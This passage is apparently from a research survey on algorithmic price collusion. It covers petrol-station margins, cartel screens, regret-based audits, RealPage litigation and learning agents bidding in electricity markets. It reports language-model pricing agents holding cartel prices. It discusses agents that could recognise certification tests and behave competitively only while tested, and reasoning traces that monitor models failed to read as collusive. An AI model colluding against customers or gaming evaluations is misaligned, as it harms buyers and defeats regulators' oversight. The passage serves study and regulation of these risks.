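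This is why duopolies, markets with exactly two sellers, matter so much to the argument. The 2021 draft treats each postcode with two stations as a duopoly and compares margins by how many of the two had the software. When neither had it, the average margin was 8.4 cents a litre. When one had it, the margin showed no statistically detectable change. When both had it, the margin was 3.2 cents higher, an increase of 38%. In the final version, Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where every station had adopted the software.

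If software only helped each station separately, one adopter should raise the market's average margin by about half as much as two, or 1.6 cents. The draft's estimate for one adopter is a fall of 0.8 cents, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.4 cents to a rise of 0.8 cents. This favours an explanation in which the two stations' pricing interacts. But the estimate for two adopters is also imprecise, with a range from 0.8 to 5.6 cents, because it comes from only about 100 duopolies.

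The comparison with lone stations is weaker. In the 2021 draft, margins rose by 0.9 cents at adopters with competitors and by 0.3 cents at adopters without competitors, but the second figure is so uncertain that the true effects in the two groups could be the same. The final version reports a much larger effect where stations had competitors.

Published accounts of the study often give other numbers, because the estimates changed between versions. A working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) gave 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for duopolies in which both stations adopted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats these figures and adds that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. Assad, Clark and colleagues are more careful, and state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software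 company or petrol brand in the study.

### A year's delay

The higher margins took about a year to appear. In the 2021 draft, margins in duopolies were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted the software and 1.2 cents higher in the next six, but neither increase was clearly different from zero. After a year, margins were 3.9 cents higher. The researchers interpret the delay as a sign that the programs had to learn not to undercut each other. If the programs had simply been bad at competing, margins should have risen at once and then fallen as the programs improved.

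The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 7.4 cents. Most stations that adopted the software did so in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so few markets have much more than a year of prices from after adoption.

The delay is also hard to reconcile with the simulations that inspired this interpretation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the German stations changed prices about once an hour, while the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments needed around a million periods to settle. At one period an hour, that would take 114 years. Even a faster procedure that needs about 50,000 periods would take almost six years. Commercial software can shorten the process by first training on past prices and sales, and it may also learn in a different way. The 2021 draft reports that a published description of a2i's algorithm does not mention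 Q-learning or deliberate experiments with prices.

The stations' behaviour after adopting the software gives more direct evidence. When both stations in a duopoly had software, each became 18 percentage points more likely to respond to the other's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also stopped undercutting the cheaper one, which happened on about one day in ten in markets without software. Assad and colleagues conclude that each program's responses, much like the punishments in simulated markets, taught the other that a price cut would win no customers.

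Part of this pattern comes from the method, though. The researchers used quick reactions to rivals as one sign that a station had adopted the software, so they were bound to find some quick reactions among adopters. That can't explain why quick reactions became more common for price cuts but not for increases. The researchers also still found a rise in margins when they identified adopters without using reaction times. However, a keen competitor would also respond quickly to a cut, and no one ran an experiment that lowered the price at a German station to see how rivals would respond.

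### Higher prices without collusion

Software could raise prices even if no program had learned to collude. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) model sellers that differ in how often they can change prices and use algorithms that respond to rivals. They show that simple algorithms can raise prices even when the sellers compete. For example, if a shop updates its prices once a week and a rival's software undercuts it within the hour, the slow shop gains little from a low price. It may as well charge more, and the rival can then charge more too.

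Assad and colleagues tested this explanation. If it applied to German petrol, a station without software should have raised its margin after its rival adopted it. They found no significant change, which is evidence against a large effect, although the model may still fit other markets better.

Wu and Zeevi's analysis and *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) both find that algorithms can reach such prices while ignoring their competitors. The five-minute reactions make this less likely for the German stations, but a researcher would need to see the programs to rule it out.

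People outside the industry also don't know which stations bought from the same supplier. If two rivals use one company's product, the company could draw on data from both and set prices that benefit them jointly. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. If the rivals use different products, the same rise in margins would have to come from the programs' reactions to each other or from some feature that the products share. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using the German data.

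### How authorities screen for cartels

Competition authorities have to search many markets with little idea of where to look, so they use screens, statistical tests that pick out suspicious prices for closer investigation. According to Idowu and colleagues, regulators of wholesale electricity look for prices that stay within a narrow range and for sudden breaks in bidding behaviour. In public procurement, researchers have trained programs on past cartel cases to recognise suspicious sets of bids, and some of these programs also worked in other countries. A flag from a screen is a reason to open an audit, but it isn't proof on its own.

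Three warning signs of a cartel are common. Prices may vary unusually little, because cartel members have to agree on every change and may mistake an unexpected one for cheating. Prices may also show a structural break, a sudden lasting shift around the date when a cartel formed or collapsed. Or prices may stop following costs, since firms that no longer fear competition need not pass on a fall in the wholesale price.

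An invented example shows how a variance screen works. Two neighbouring stations charge the same price as each other in each of five weeks. The table gives the wholesale cost and the price, in cents per litre before tax, under four conditions.

| What is happening | Weekly cost | Weekly price | Average price | Standard deviation of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 158, 164, 155, 167, 156 | 178, 184, 175, 187, 176 | 180 | 4.7 |
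| Cartel | 158, 164, 155, 167, 156 | 188, 189, 188, 187, 188 | 188 | 0.6 |
| Competition with steady costs | 168, 169, 168, 167, 168 | 188, 189, 188, 187, 188 | 188 | 0.6 |
| Same software at both stations | 158, 164, 155, 167, 156 | 180, 181, 180, 179, 180 | 180 | 0.6 |

The standard deviation measures how far prices typically lie from their average. Economists often divide it by the average price to compare cheap and expensive goods. The result is 2.6% under ordinary competition and 0.3% in the cartel. An authority that flags any market where this figure falls by more than half would detect the cartel.

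It would also flag the third market, where the stations have done nothing wrong. Each adds 20 cents to its cost, as in the first market, but the wholesale price is now higher and steadier, so the prices match the cartel's every week. The two markets can be told apart only with cost data, which show that the competing stations' margin is always 20 cents, while the cartel's averages 28 and varies between 20 and 33.

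The fourth market fails all three screens, although neither station's program uses the other station's price. Both stations have bought the same program, which charges 20 cents above a long-run average of the wholesale cost because its maker thinks that drivers dislike frequent price changes. As a result, the variance falls, prices no longer follow weekly costs, and there is a clear break in the week of installation. The average margin is still 20 cents, which is the only reassuring sign. If the maker had set the margin at 28 cents for every station, that sign would be gone too, and drivers would pay more because the stations shared a supplier, even though neither program had adjusted to the other.

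*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) warns that an authority that relies only on outcomes may punish lawful conduct or fail to act.

Screens can also miss coordination. After both stations in a German duopoly adopted pricing software, margins rose by more than a third, but the gap between the stations' average daily prices did not change measurably. Adopters also tended to change their prices more often. An authority screening for rigid or converging prices would probably have missed these markets. Human cartels keep prices stable partly because they need to meet to coordinate changes, whereas software can follow a rival's new price in minutes without a meeting.

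Tracking how prices respond to costs may not help much to detect collusion in petrol either. *Collusion and Price Transmission* (Hagman, 2024), a student thesis, classed pairs of German petrol brands as collusive if their prices depended on whether they were neighbours. These brands' stations responded to rises and falls in the crude oil price in the same way as other stations. Either collusion did not change how these stations passed on costs, or the method picked out the wrong brands.

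### Later evidence from real markets

Other field studies have found effects of pricing software, though they don't all concern the same mechanism. Lee cites Musolff's work, which documents patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. The software there mostly follows simple rules for reacting to rivals' prices, so a person may have designed the pattern, whereas a learning program would have to discover it.

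Rental housing provides evidence about shared suppliers. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) reports Calder-Wang and Kim's (2026) finding that a pricing algorithm used by many landlords takes competitors' profits into account. An ordinary landlord who raises the rent loses tenants to the building next door. A program that also gives weight to the neighbour's profit offsets part of that loss with the neighbour's gain, so it recommends a higher rent. This harms tenants much as a cartel would, but one program can do it without rivals reacting to each other.

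*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* studies electricity markets, where outside companies supply software that writes a firm's entire schedule of offers. Offers written by the same provider's software moved together more than offers from different providers. The difference grew after a reform in July 2025 gave bidders better information about the state of the market. Offers also moved together more in regions dominated by fewer providers.

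This could be correlated behaviour, which better public information would strengthen. The study also found that the average offer in a region varied more over the day where fewer providers dominated, which contradicts the usual expectation about variance. After the reform, offers rose when electricity was scarce and fell when it was plentiful, as prices should when bidders are better informed. A screen for unusually steady prices would not have flagged either pattern.

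The effect of pricing software on a market also depends on whether people adopt it and follow its recommendations. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave participants in a laboratory market the choice of adopting a pricing algorithm, and in one version they could override its advice. It found only limited evidence that algorithms encouraged collusion, and concludes that studies which ignore this choice may overestimate the risk. Petrol station owners seem to intervene less. Kalibrate, a software supplier, has said that 80 to 90% of them leave its algorithm's default operation alone, although a company selling automation has reason to quote a high figure.

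Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software that petrol stations use. The census would replace the inferred adoption dates with real ones and show whether margins rose more where both stations had bought their software from the same company.

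## An audit of a seller's own price record

Screens for cartels need a baseline for the whole market, and regulators often lack the cost data to build one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking each seller separately. Anyone who uses a pricing algorithm would have to show, from their own records, that they set prices close to their best response to the market. The regulator would not need to read the seller's code or know what its rivals charged, and a seller could pass regardless of what its rivals did.

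### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a seller with unit cost c charges pₜ in round t. Let xₜ(p) be the quantity it would have sold at some other price p, given what its rivals charged in that round. Its profit would then have been

uₜ(p) = (p − c) xₜ(p).

Best-in-hindsight regret is how much more the seller could have earned per round, over T rounds, by sticking to the best single price:

max over p of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)].

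Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. Let σ be a replacement rule, such as "charge 1.50 whenever I charged 2.05, and otherwise change nothing". Calibrated regret is

max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Calibrated regret is never smaller than best-in-hindsight regret, because one possible rule replaces every price with a single fixed price. Hartline and colleagues count a seller as non-collusive if its calibrated regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. If every seller in a market meets this condition, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which prices may move together but no seller, knowing its own price, would gain by changing it.

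In Lee's market with four language models, a firm that charged 1.50 while its rivals held the cartel price of 2.05 would earn 0.34 a period, compared with 0.20 if it also charged 2.05. A firm that charges 2.05 throughout therefore has a regret of at least 0.14 a period, and fails the audit if the regulator's limit is 0.10. If all four firms charge the Nash price of 1.33, their regret is zero and they pass.

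A low price does not guarantee that a seller passes the audit. Under the same demand formula, a firm that charged 1.33 while its rivals charged 2.05 would earn about 0.27 per period, when it could have earned 0.355 by charging 1.60. Its regret would be about 0.09, which is close to the limit.

The calculation deliberately ignores retaliation. It uses the prices that rivals actually charged in each round, so the 0.14 stays the same even if a cut would have started a price war a week later. A patient seller may earn most by holding 2.05 to avoid that war, which is the behaviour the regulator wants to catch. But a seller that never considered cutting its price would have the same regret. The Gemini firms that froze at 3.00, for example, would fail the audit by a wide margin.

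### Why the weaker measure lets collusion through

Hartline and colleagues give an example of a colluding seller with no best-in-hindsight regret. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the better deal, if either is worth its price. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

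Under these assumptions, Seller 1 earns 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so its best-in-hindsight regret is slightly negative. But Seller 1 did well only because it gave some buyers a discount. If it had kept the discount and charged everyone else 0.60 instead of 0.66, it would have earned 0.191. Calibrated regret includes this loss because it is calculated separately for each price, using only the rounds in which the seller charged that price. For the same reason, charging more on busy weekdays doesn't in itself raise a hotel's calibrated regret, even if every other hotel in the district does so too.

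The weaker measure can fail even when no seller has private information, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Many standard learning programs rank prices by their total past earnings and almost never choose one that is clearly behind. A rival can exploit this long memory. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains the weakness with a game in which the program has three actions and the rival changes its own behaviour halfway through. With 400 rounds, the program's payoffs could be:

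| Program's action | Payoff per round, first 200 | Payoff per round, last 200 | Total if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | −1 | −100 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program chooses A for 200 rounds and earns 100. A then loses 1 a round, so after another 100 rounds its total is back to zero and the program moves to C. By now B pays 1 a round, but it would have lost 200 in the first half, so its total only gets back to zero at the end. The program also finishes with zero. No single action would have done better, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But choosing B instead of C in the last 100 rounds would have earned it 100, which is a calibrated regret of 0.25 a round. The rival profits from every round in which the program chooses C.

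In earlier examples of this kind, the manipulator had high best-in-hindsight regret, so an auditor could still have caught it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market with steady demand in which neither seller has any such regret in the long run, yet both charge more than the equilibrium price in a constant fraction of rounds and earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium. An auditor who used best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker measure, would pass both sellers.

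### What the seller must record

An auditor can see what a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 proposal therefore requires the seller to draw its price at random in every round, although the seller may give its preferred prices much higher probabilities. The seller records each price's probability, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.

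To estimate sales at a rarely used price, the auditor divides the quantity sold by the seller's probability of choosing that price. Suppose a seller charges 1.50 in 2% of rounds and sells 0.68 units each time. The auditor counts 0.68/0.02 = 34 for each of those rounds and zero for every other round, which gives an average of 0.68 across all rounds. This works even if rivals keep changing their prices, but an estimate from so few rounds is very noisy.

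The regulator also doesn't know the seller's exact cost. It sets a plausible range, uses the cost within that range that gives the lowest regret, and adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the result is no more than twice a target r. Hartline and colleagues show that the test is reliable after

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (k p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest of them, π the smallest probability the seller gives to any price and α the accepted chance of error.

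For Lee's market, suppose there are ten possible prices up to 2.50, the seller tries each at least 1% of the time, r is 0.05 and α is 5%. The formula then gives about 42 billion rounds, which would take more than 1,300 years at one price a second. A better analysis might lower the number, but the test as written takes its margin of error from the same calculation, so even a seller with no regret would need about a quarter of those rounds to pass. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the requirement is large and suggests the method for online markets with very frequent sales. Experimenting also costs the seller money. In this example, it would have to charge a random price in a tenth of all rounds.

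### Prices the seller never tried

Under the 2024 rules, a shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 could not pass the audit, even if it competed fiercely. Hartline and colleagues' 2025 version lets sellers leave some prices untried, but the auditor uses worst-case estimates of sales at those prices. The auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it tried, or, if it tried no lower price, that every customer would have bought. The result is the pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the data.

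A seller still can't pass by always charging one good price. Suppose a firm in Lee's market always charges 1.33, as do its three rivals, and sells about 0.25 units per period. The auditor has to assume that the firm would have sold just as much at 2.50, for a profit of about 0.37 instead of 0.08. Its pessimistic regret is about 0.29, so it fails, although its true regret is zero. To pass, it would have to try higher prices and show that customers leave. It could skip prices below about 1.08, because even selling to every customer at those prices would earn it no more than it already earns.

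Hartline and colleagues defend this by putting the burden of proof on the seller. They also prove that an auditor who wants to be sure to catch high regret can't be more lenient on the same data. But language models that keep to one price, as Lee's Claude firms usually did, would fail by default because they leave an auditor almost nothing to estimate regret from.

### Passing with a higher cost

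A more serious weakness is that a high price looks competitive if the seller's costs are high. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two sellers that used a simple form of Q-learning with no memory of past prices. The sellers' costs were 0.1 and 0.2, and they mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the limit of 0.006 used in the example. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003, so a regulator who thought that cost plausible would have passed the seller.

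(That comparison leaves out the margin of error. The simulation ran for a million rounds, but the programs tried some prices only about once in 1,900. With a 5% chance of error, the formula gives a margin of about 150, in a market where no price exceeds 1.)

The same thing can happen in Lee's market. Under the demand formula, a firm with a unit cost of about 1.75 would maximize its profit by charging 2.05 when its three rivals also charge 2.05. If the regulator can't rule out a cost of 1.75, four firms with a true cost of 1 can charge the full cartel price of 2.05 and still look competitive.

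How much this matters depends on the industry. Researchers could subtract a known wholesale cost from German petrol prices, so a regulator could set a narrow range there. The cost of one more hotel guest is much harder to estimate. Hartline and colleagues suggest that the regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, and that outside suppliers of pricing software log the cost each client enters. A log would help with programs like those in the simulation, which used their true costs, but it would not stop a seller from entering a false cost.

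### Judging a run of prices

Suppose a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and ends up running the competitive one. Hartline, Wang and Zhang would let the seller pass, even if the auditor has evidence of the coin toss. Regret is calculated from the prices in a single run, and the collusive program set none of the prices in this one. They prove that nobody can detect a collusive algorithm, as opposed to a collusive outcome, from such data alone.

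A seller that passes the audit may therefore still behave differently next month or against other rivals. Forcing price cuts, as Tran and Yu did, can reveal more about how an agent would behave, but it requires a copy of the agent, whereas an audit requires only the log.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that sellers who optimise well can keep prices above the competitive level without threatening to punish price cuts, if one seller commits to an algorithm and the other then chooses its prices with that algorithm in mind. Most economists hold that such sellers need these threats.

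In a simple example, two sellers have no costs, the cheaper one takes every customer, and nobody pays more than €1. Seller A charges €1.00 in a random half of the rounds and €0.45 in the other half, and never looks at Seller B's price. Seller B uses a program that learns from experience. At €0.44, B would sell in every round and earn €0.44 a round. At €0.99, it sells in only half the rounds but earns about €0.50 a round on average, so it settles on that price. Seller A sells in the other half of the rounds at €0.45, earning about €0.23 a round on average. Customers pay €0.72 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

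Seller A can't be threatening anyone, because its prices don't depend on what B does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if B's program has vanishing best-in-hindsight regret and A earns at least as much as it would with random prices, both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue. In some cases, neither seller could gain by switching to any other algorithm. The researchers suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand to cover such strategies.

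Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that this isn't collusion, because collusion takes at least two willing parties and only Seller A behaves non-competitively. Seller B just finds the best price for the demand it faces, as any good pricing program should. Any reasonable definition of collusion must leave a seller some way not to collude, and B has no better way to compete.

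The audit confirms this. B has no regret and passes. A fails because, given B's price of €0.99, it could have earned €0.98 in every round instead of about €0.23. A has a good reason not to charge €0.98, since B's program would soon learn to undercut it and the price would start to fall. Hartline regards this kind of foresight as exactly what a regulator has to restrain.

If tacit coordination means that agents adjust to one another's expected reactions, Hartline is right that the term doesn't apply here, since only A looks ahead. Customers pay €0.72 whether or not it applies. Hartline also concedes that a regulator may be unable to tell a manipulator from a naive seller that never optimised its prices, and would then have to act against both.

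Real followers may not be as innocent as Seller B. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the DeepSeek followers also held back from deeper price cuts. At the average prices, a DeepSeek firm earned about 0.20 a period by slightly undercutting Gemini, but could have earned about 0.26 by cutting its price to 1.50.

### What learning programs reveal to each other

Some lawmakers want to stop pricing algorithms from passing information to one another, even implicitly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that no such rule can work for algorithms that learn well.

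Play is said to generate valuable information if a program earns more by varying its action than the best fixed action would have earned. In the earlier game with actions A, B and C, suppose a program keeps its calibrated regret at zero or below whatever happens. It has to choose A throughout the first half, which earns it 100. In the second half it can't choose A for more than 100 rounds, because choosing C in place of A would then have earned more. It can't choose C either, because B earns more. So it chooses B for at least 100 rounds and finishes with at least 100, while the best fixed action earns nothing. The program's switch from A to B is a useful signal of what the other side is doing.

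The full theorem replaces the scripted opponent with another learning program. This opponent must be a "smooth learner", one that shifts only gradually between two options with nearly equal payoffs. Several standard algorithms qualify, but programs that guess a strategy and then jump to another do not. For any program with vanishing calibrated regret against such an opponent, there are games in which valuable information arises, and the advantage from it does not fade as play continues. A ban on all implicit information would therefore exclude the programs that would do best in a regret audit.

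The theorem is about the worst case, and Hartline and colleagues accept that their games may not resemble ordinary markets. They also define "information" very broadly, to include anything useful that a program picks up from its own profits, such as that a rival has become cheaper. A rule that stops landlords from feeding confidential rents into shared software is much narrower, and the theorem is no argument against it. Hartline and colleagues themselves favour closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of pooled data about competitors.

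### Agreements, RealPage and the new statutes

In the United States, a seller generally breaks antitrust law only if it has made an agreement. Hartline and colleagues' 2024 paper traces how courts came to this position. In 1939 and 1946, the Supreme Court found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement. In 1993, it called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". An appeals court confirmed in 2015 that tacit collusion alone does not violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. Courts may still infer a conspiracy from matching prices if other evidence tends to rule out independent decisions.

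Judges took this view because they saw no workable remedy for tacit collusion, not because they thought it harmless. Stephen Breyer wrote in 1988 that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy", since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. The regret audit is an attempt at such an order. It measures a seller against its best price in each round with the rivals' prices held fixed, and ignores how they would later react.

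The case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, fits the older law better. The Justice Department's 2024 suit alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents, so the government could point to a channel of communication. RealPage has since settled with the federal government, but a group of states is asking the court to let their own claims continue, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

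In a separate class action brought by renters, a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, cites a legal expert who doubts that this resolves the issue of algorithmic pricing. The settling defendants deny any wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements leave open whether using the software was illegal.

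California and New York both passed statutes on algorithmic pricing in 2025. New York's concerns landlords who use algorithms to set rents. California's, AB 325, amends the state's antitrust act. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes AB 325 as protecting plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Hartline and colleagues (2026) class both statutes as complete bans on algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with that description. They also criticise a federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, for trying to close every channel of communication between algorithms. The bill was introduced in the Senate in January 2025 and went to the Judiciary Committee.

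An audit could fit into antitrust law under a per se rule, where courts treat a practice as illegal without examining its effects, or under the rule of reason, where they weigh its purpose, its effects and the state of the market. Hartline and colleagues would make failing the audit a per se violation and use the rule of reason to decide which costs are plausible. Under either rule, legislators would have to go beyond the agreement requirement.

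### Certifying agents before they trade

*Collusion Risks* proposes testing agents before firms may use them. Its experiments used a small open model from DeepSeek in a market with two sellers. Told only to maximise profit, the agents charged 1.67 on average and reached a collusion index of 0.44. When the researchers also told them to avoid collusion, the index fell to 0.19, but the average price rose to 1.90. The instruction had made the agents worse at earning money and customers worse off. (A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, responded better to such instructions.)

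The agents' written reasoning did not help detect collusion. The researchers could move the index from 0.01 to 0.78 by altering the model's internal activity. They then had seven language models read the agents' reasoning and score how collusive it was, but none of their scores followed the change in the index.

Under the proposal, examiners would look only at prices and profits. They would run each agent in test markets that are kept secret and changed often, against copies of itself and against known colluders and competitors. To pass, an agent would have to price near the Nash level. Low profits would not be enough, since absurdly high prices could also cause them. The certificate would cover one prompt template and lapse if the firm added instructions or retrained the model.

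An agent might recognise the examination and compete only while it lasts. *Collusion Risks* compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed emissions tests but polluted on the road. Hartline and colleagues cite the same scandal to argue for auditing data from real sales. But their audit needs enormous amounts of it, and customers may overpay while the seller collects it. In contrast, an examiner can rerun a market of 300 periods many times before any customer pays.

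There is also a case for leaving tacit collusion lawful. The law lets human managers watch competitors, follow a price leader and decide not to start a price war. A stricter rule for software could punish a firm for automating what its rival's managers may lawfully do. A regret audit would also fail firms whose programs are merely bad at pricing. *Collusion Risks* argues, however, that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is difficult and unstable, and that AI agents remove this difficulty.

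The evidence for that reply is mixed. The rise in German petrol margins supports it, but most of the language models Tran and Yu tested did not punish price cuts, and Lee's DeepSeek firms often competed. These results do not justify presuming that every such agent colludes.

Hartline and colleagues mention a milder option, a safe harbour for algorithms that pass a statistical test on their sales data. Passing would give a firm some protection from a lawsuit, but failing the test or never keeping the records would not automatically mean the firm had broken the law.

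## Learning agents that bid in electricity markets

A seller that customers can't do without can charge far above cost and still pass a regret audit, because its most profitable price is high. Power stations are often in this position, because people use almost as much electricity when the price rises, and a power line can bring in only a limited amount from elsewhere.

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW). A line can carry 70 MW from outside, and the town's only generator can produce 60 MW. Every producer has a cost of €20 per megawatt-hour. Total capacity exceeds demand by 30 MW, but the local generator must still supply at least 30 MW because the line can't carry the rest. If the market allows prices up to €4,000 per megawatt-hour, the generator can bid €4,000, sell 30 MW and make a profit of about €119,000 an hour. It needs no help from other producers, and they can't punish it. On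 a mild night when the town needs only 65 MW, the line can carry all of it, and the generator would sell nothing at that price. If the line could carry 100 MW, the generator would not have this power at either level of demand.

Unilateral market power is one firm's ability to raise the price profitably on its own. Firms have joint market power if they could raise the price only by acting together, and tacit collusion is one way of using it. Both kinds of market power can produce the same high profits. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated markets with learning agents and tried to tell the two apart.

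### Eighteen simulated markets

Four learning programs each ran one generator, with capacities of 42, 35, 40 and 40 MW, on a grid with seven locations. In every round the programs submitted bids, and the grid operator chose the cheapest combination that met demand everywhere without overloading a line. Each location had its own price, equal to the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity there, and generators earned the price at their location even if their bids were lower.

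Each program chose a single number from 0 to 4,000, which set how steeply its bids rose above its true cost as it produced more. For example, a program that chose 24 for a generator with a cost of €20 would offer the first twelfth of its capacity at €21 and the last twelfth at €43. A program that chose 0 would bid its true cost for all of its capacity. After each round, a program received its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids.

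Seredyński and Tsaousoglou created 18 markets by varying total demand, the generators' costs and the limits on the lines. Total demand was 66, 85 or 96 MW. The generators' costs were all €20, ranged from €10 to €30, or ranged from €1 to €40. The lines either had limits or could carry any amount. The programs trained for 100,000 rounds in each market, and the results come from the last 10,000, after the programs had stopped experimenting at random.

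The benchmark was the price that would result if every generator bid its true cost. This price is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find once a market includes a realistic grid. But it is a lower baseline than the Nash profit that Lee's collusion index starts from, so a generator that uses its unilateral market power appears to overcharge even if it coordinates with nobody.

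When the lines had no limits, prices were generally only modestly above the benchmark and showed no clear pattern across demand or costs. With limits, markups were much higher, rose with demand, and were larger when the generators had similar costs.

The effects of the grid and demand fit the town example, since a full line shuts out competitors and high demand uses up their spare capacity. The effect of costs is harder to interpret. Economists often expect firms with similar costs to collude more easily, but some of the pattern may arise because the markup is measured as a percentage of the competitive price. If a full line forces the €40 generator to run, the competitive price at its location rises, so the same markup in euros is a smaller percentage.

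### Three tests for tacit collusion

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then chose three markets with line limits for closer study. They wanted markets where prices were fairly stable, the programs weren't simply bidding the maximum, and at least one generator could have earned more in the short run by changing its bids. Because they picked the most suspicious cases, their results can't show how often such programs learn to collude.

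The punishment test resembles the forced price cuts that Calvano and colleagues used. After training, the researchers take control of one generator and, in every round, submit the bids that would earn it the most if its rivals repeated their previous bids. The other programs keep using the strategies they learned. If they are colluding, they should lower their bids so that the deviating generator earns less, and later return to their old bids.

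In the short-sight test, the researchers retrain the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. If collusion was keeping prices and profits high, both should fall.

The best-response test starts from the bids the programs have learned. Each generator in turn switches to the bid that earns it the most against the others' current bids, and the process repeats. If the generators were colluding, the first ones to switch should initially earn more but eventually earn less than they did before the test. That would suggest they had been giving up a short-term profit to avoid a worse outcome later.

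| | Low demand, costs €1–40 | Low demand, costs €10–30 | Medium demand, costs €1–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment test | All three rivals lower their bids, then return | Two of three rivals do so | No clear punishment |
| Short-sight test | Bids stay high, punishment disappears | Bids stay high, punishment disappears | Bids barely change |
| Best-response test | Early gain, then generally lower profits | Early gain, then lower profits for all | No such pattern |
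| Researchers' interpretation | Consistent with collusion | Consistent with collusion | Structural market power |

In the first of these markets, the 42 MW generator, which had a cost of €20, deviated. Its three rivals lowered their bids sharply, its profit fell, and the bids later drifted back up. In the market with medium demand, the researchers took over the generator with a cost of €40. The other programs hardly reacted, and the generator kept its gain. Prices in that market were also well above cost, but there was no sign that the programs were keeping them there by reacting to one another.

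In the low-demand market with costs of €10 to €30, the 35 MW generator left the other two to punish the deviation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that it was free-riding, because its rivals could do this without its help.

### How strong the evidence for collusion is

In the short-sight test, the researchers expected short-sighted programs to bid lower, but in all three markets some bids rose slightly, others fell slightly, and there was no general fall. The researchers still count the test as evidence of collusion in the two low-demand markets, because the programs no longer punished a deviation. But that result was close to guaranteed, because a program with almost no memory can hardly respond to what a rival did a few rounds earlier.

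A short-sighted program that kept its memory would have been a better control because, like the baseline Tran and Yu used, it would have shown how much of the generators' reaction was ordinary competition.

The high bids of the short-sighted programs are more informative than the missing punishments, because these programs, unlike the programs without memory in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, kept their bids high with no threat of punishment. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that structural power supported high prices in the low-demand markets too. The programs there may well have learned to punish one another, but it's unclear how much this added to what customers paid.

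The training also gives reasons for caution. Each program learned with the help of a critic, a second program that estimated how much a bid would earn in the long run. The critics could use information about the whole market, which competing companies would not normally share. The researchers also don't report repeating the training from different random starts, even though Lee's repeated runs of one market sometimes ended at very different prices. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe their results as an alarm bell and not as conclusive, which seems right.

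### Pivotal suppliers

Electricity regulators can measure a generator's power before anyone uses it. A supplier is pivotal if the others can't meet demand without it. The residual supply index shows how close a supplier is to that point:

RSIᵢ = (K − kᵢ) / D,

where K is the total capacity, kᵢ is supplier *i*'s capacity and D is demand. Below 1, the supplier is pivotal. Regulators can calculate the same index for a group by subtracting the capacity of all its members.

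An example market has a demand of 100 MW and five suppliers with capacities of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 20 MW, which total 160 MW.

| Suppliers that hold back | Capacity left (MW) | Index | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 110 | 1.10 | No |
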